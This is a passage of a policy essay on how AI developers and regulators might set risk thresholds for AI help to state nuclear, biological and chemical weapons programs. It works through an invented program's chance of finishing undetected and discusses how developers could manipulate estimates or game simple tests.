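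The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) reviewed six methods of this kind, including the forum's. It judged typical measures such as difficulty, cost, time and detection to be reasonable, but warned that combining experts' scores can make their opinions look like the output of an objective model. Most of the methods handled uncertainty badly. The council found only two examples of US government decisions that had used them. Officials avoided them partly because they did not want to rely on a "single rolled-up measure".

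**Final outcome.** A single outcome also combines several dimensions into one measure, but how much each dimension counts depends on how a program works rather than on weights someone chose. Murray and colleagues estimate probabilities rather than costs for a related reason. To express everything as a cost, they would have to convert time, money and knowledge into one another. They also point out that a capability too weak to cause concern alone can cause concern in combination with another, as happens with Model A.

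A final outcome can also include technical success. Suppose the invented program's weapon has a 40 percent chance of working without AI and a 50 percent chance with it. Combined with Model A's other effects, this increase would raise the chance of secretly producing a working weapon from 9 to 17 percent.

The typical error is trusting the risk model too much. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly", since a forecast that cyberattacks will do ten times as much damage would look wrong if damage stayed the same. This is an advantage for cyberattacks because they are common, but secret weapons programs are so rare that a wrong forecast could go unnoticed for decades.

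Methods developed for cyberattacks can also leave out how much time AI saves, which may matter most to a state. Murray and colleagues save effort by not estimating AI's effect on steps that attackers would already complete more than 85 percent of the time. A state's experts might already succeed at many steps, so an evaluator who took the same shortcut would have to estimate separately how much sooner AI would let them finish.

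### How much the example depends on its assumptions

Discovery doesn't always stop a program. Outsiders suspected North Korea of seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but it still tested one in 2006. The discovery rate is also a guess. This table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Model A's two cuts.

| Assumption | Chance of success without AI | With Model A | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
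|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22% | 34% | 12 | 52% |
| Only half of discoveries stop the program | 47% | 58% | 11 | 23% |
| Discovery rate of 0.1 a year | 61% | 70% | 9 | 15% |
| Discovery rate of 0.6 a year | 5% | 12% | 7 | 132% |

Success means finishing without being stopped. The relative rise varies far more than the rise in percentage points, which supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to express added risk in absolute terms. They note that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. Even in absolute terms, though, Model A crosses a 10-point threshold in only two of the four rows, so an evaluator should report a range and say which assumptions matter most.

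Discovery rates also change during a program. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a year for three years of research and 0.6 a year for two years of production. Without AI, the chance of finishing undetected is still 22 percent. It rises to 31 percent if Model A saves its six months during research and to 38 percent if it saves them during production.

Speed and concealment can work against each other too. A program that rushes may have to buy more equipment each month and attract more attention. If finishing 10 percent sooner raised the discovery rate by 11 percent, the program's overall chance of being discovered before it finished would stay about the same.

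The example also assumes that a program already exists. According to the National Academies, some analysts calculate the risk of proliferation by multiplying, for each route to a weapon, the probability that a state chooses it, its chance of success and the consequences, then adding up the results. A better chance of success could tempt more governments to try, as Allison and Herzog assume in one version of their model. If the number of governments starting programs rose by half and Model A also raised each program's chance of finishing undetected by half, the expected number of programs that finished undetected would rise 2.3-fold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this link between the number of attempts and the chance of success.

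AI developers are poorly placed to judge which governments might start a program, because they lack the necessary intelligence reporting. A developer's threshold should therefore track how much a model would help an existing program. Governments can add their own estimates of how many programs there might be.

### A separate trigger for novel agents

A single estimate can combine time and discovery because both affect the same chance. A novel agent also changes how much harm a weapon could do, which is so uncertain that including it would make the whole estimate unreliable.

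Methods for estimating risk also tend to handle rare, extreme outcomes badly. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few disasters could cause most of the harm, and they recommend modeling such disasters separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies their method to cyberattacks, adds that decision-makers may care more about the chance of harm above a certain level than about the average harm.

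A developer could therefore use two rules, strengthening protections if a model gave substantial help with designing novel agents or if the combined estimate for known weapons crossed its limit. To avoid double counting, the combined estimate for biology would cover only known agents. Anthropic already has separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons, although only the threshold for novel weapons concerns expert teams.

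One objection to a separate threshold for novel agents is that the boundary is unclear, because almost any modified agent is new in some way. Evaluators could draw the boundary by asking whether existing tests, vaccines and treatments would still work. A second objection is that the threshold could draw attention away from faster nuclear programs, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current weapons thresholds cover. That is a good reason to add a nuclear threshold, but it doesn't justify dropping the one for novel agents.

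### Separate thresholds for each class of weapon

Nuclear, biological and chemical programs differ too much for one combined estimate. The nuclear estimate should combine time and the discovery rate for a stated starting point. For states with working plants, it should also include output. The estimate for known biological agents should use the chance of ever producing an effective weapon, and the chemical estimate should include the quantity of agent.

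Splitting an overall limit by weapon class can accidentally weaken it. If a regulator split one limit into three and gave each class the full original allowance, it would permit up to three times as much risk in total. Koessler and colleagues describe the reverse change in US rules for rocket launches. The rules used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the sum of the old limits.

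The classes do not need equal shares. A regulator that thought novel biological agents could do the most harm might allow the smallest increase in probability for that class.

### The case for simple thresholds

A full risk model takes too much work to repeat for every release. In Murray and colleagues' method, a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the specific danger, and few people understand both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models and had language models simulate the experts for the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes risk modeling in this field as "nascent" and says the limits of using expert judgment to fill gaps in the data remain underexplored.

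Risk estimates are also easy to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that regulators may have to make their own estimates as a check. A developer that wanted to release Model A could report a rise of 7 percentage points instead of 12 by assuming a discovery rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and outsiders would struggle to prove that assumption wrong.

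Vague thresholds leave even more room for this. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Anthropic acknowledges that its flexible approach creates a problem, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

A simple threshold can still draw on a risk model. In the invented program, the chance of finishing undetected depends only on the time needed multiplied by the discovery rate. A regulator could express the time and discovery rate with a model's help as fractions of their original values, multiply the two fractions, and require stronger protections if the result is 0.75 or less. A result of 0.75 corresponds to a rise of about 10 percentage points in the chance of finishing undetected. Models A, B and C score 0.72, 0.70 and 0.72, so all three would need stronger protections.

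Developers and governments could divide the work, because developers know what their models can do and governments have the intelligence about weapons programs. A government panel would choose the reference program, estimate how much AI lowers the discovery rate, and tell developers only how much time a model may save. The limit would be 25 percent if AI had no effect on discovery, but about 6 percent if AI lowered the discovery rate by 20 percent, because 0.94 × 0.8 is roughly 0.75. Developers would have to test only one dimension, and the panel could update the limit when its estimates changed.

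No affordable trial with expert teams could detect a 6 percent saving, so the developer would have to estimate it from individual tasks. That estimate would be uncertain, and a regulator would have to decide how strict to make the limit. A stricter limit catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones.

Two limits would make the choice less stark. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that forbid risks above an upper limit and require operators to reduce risks between the upper and lower limits as far as is reasonably practicable. For AI, crossing the lower limit could require more testing or a report to the regulator, and crossing the upper one could require stronger protections. Anthropic says earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with weaker requirements may be sensible for automated research, and the same idea could work for weapons.

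Developers could learn to pass a simple test without making their models safer, for example by choosing tasks on which the model does badly. The government panel should therefore choose the tasks, replace them regularly and keep some of them secret.
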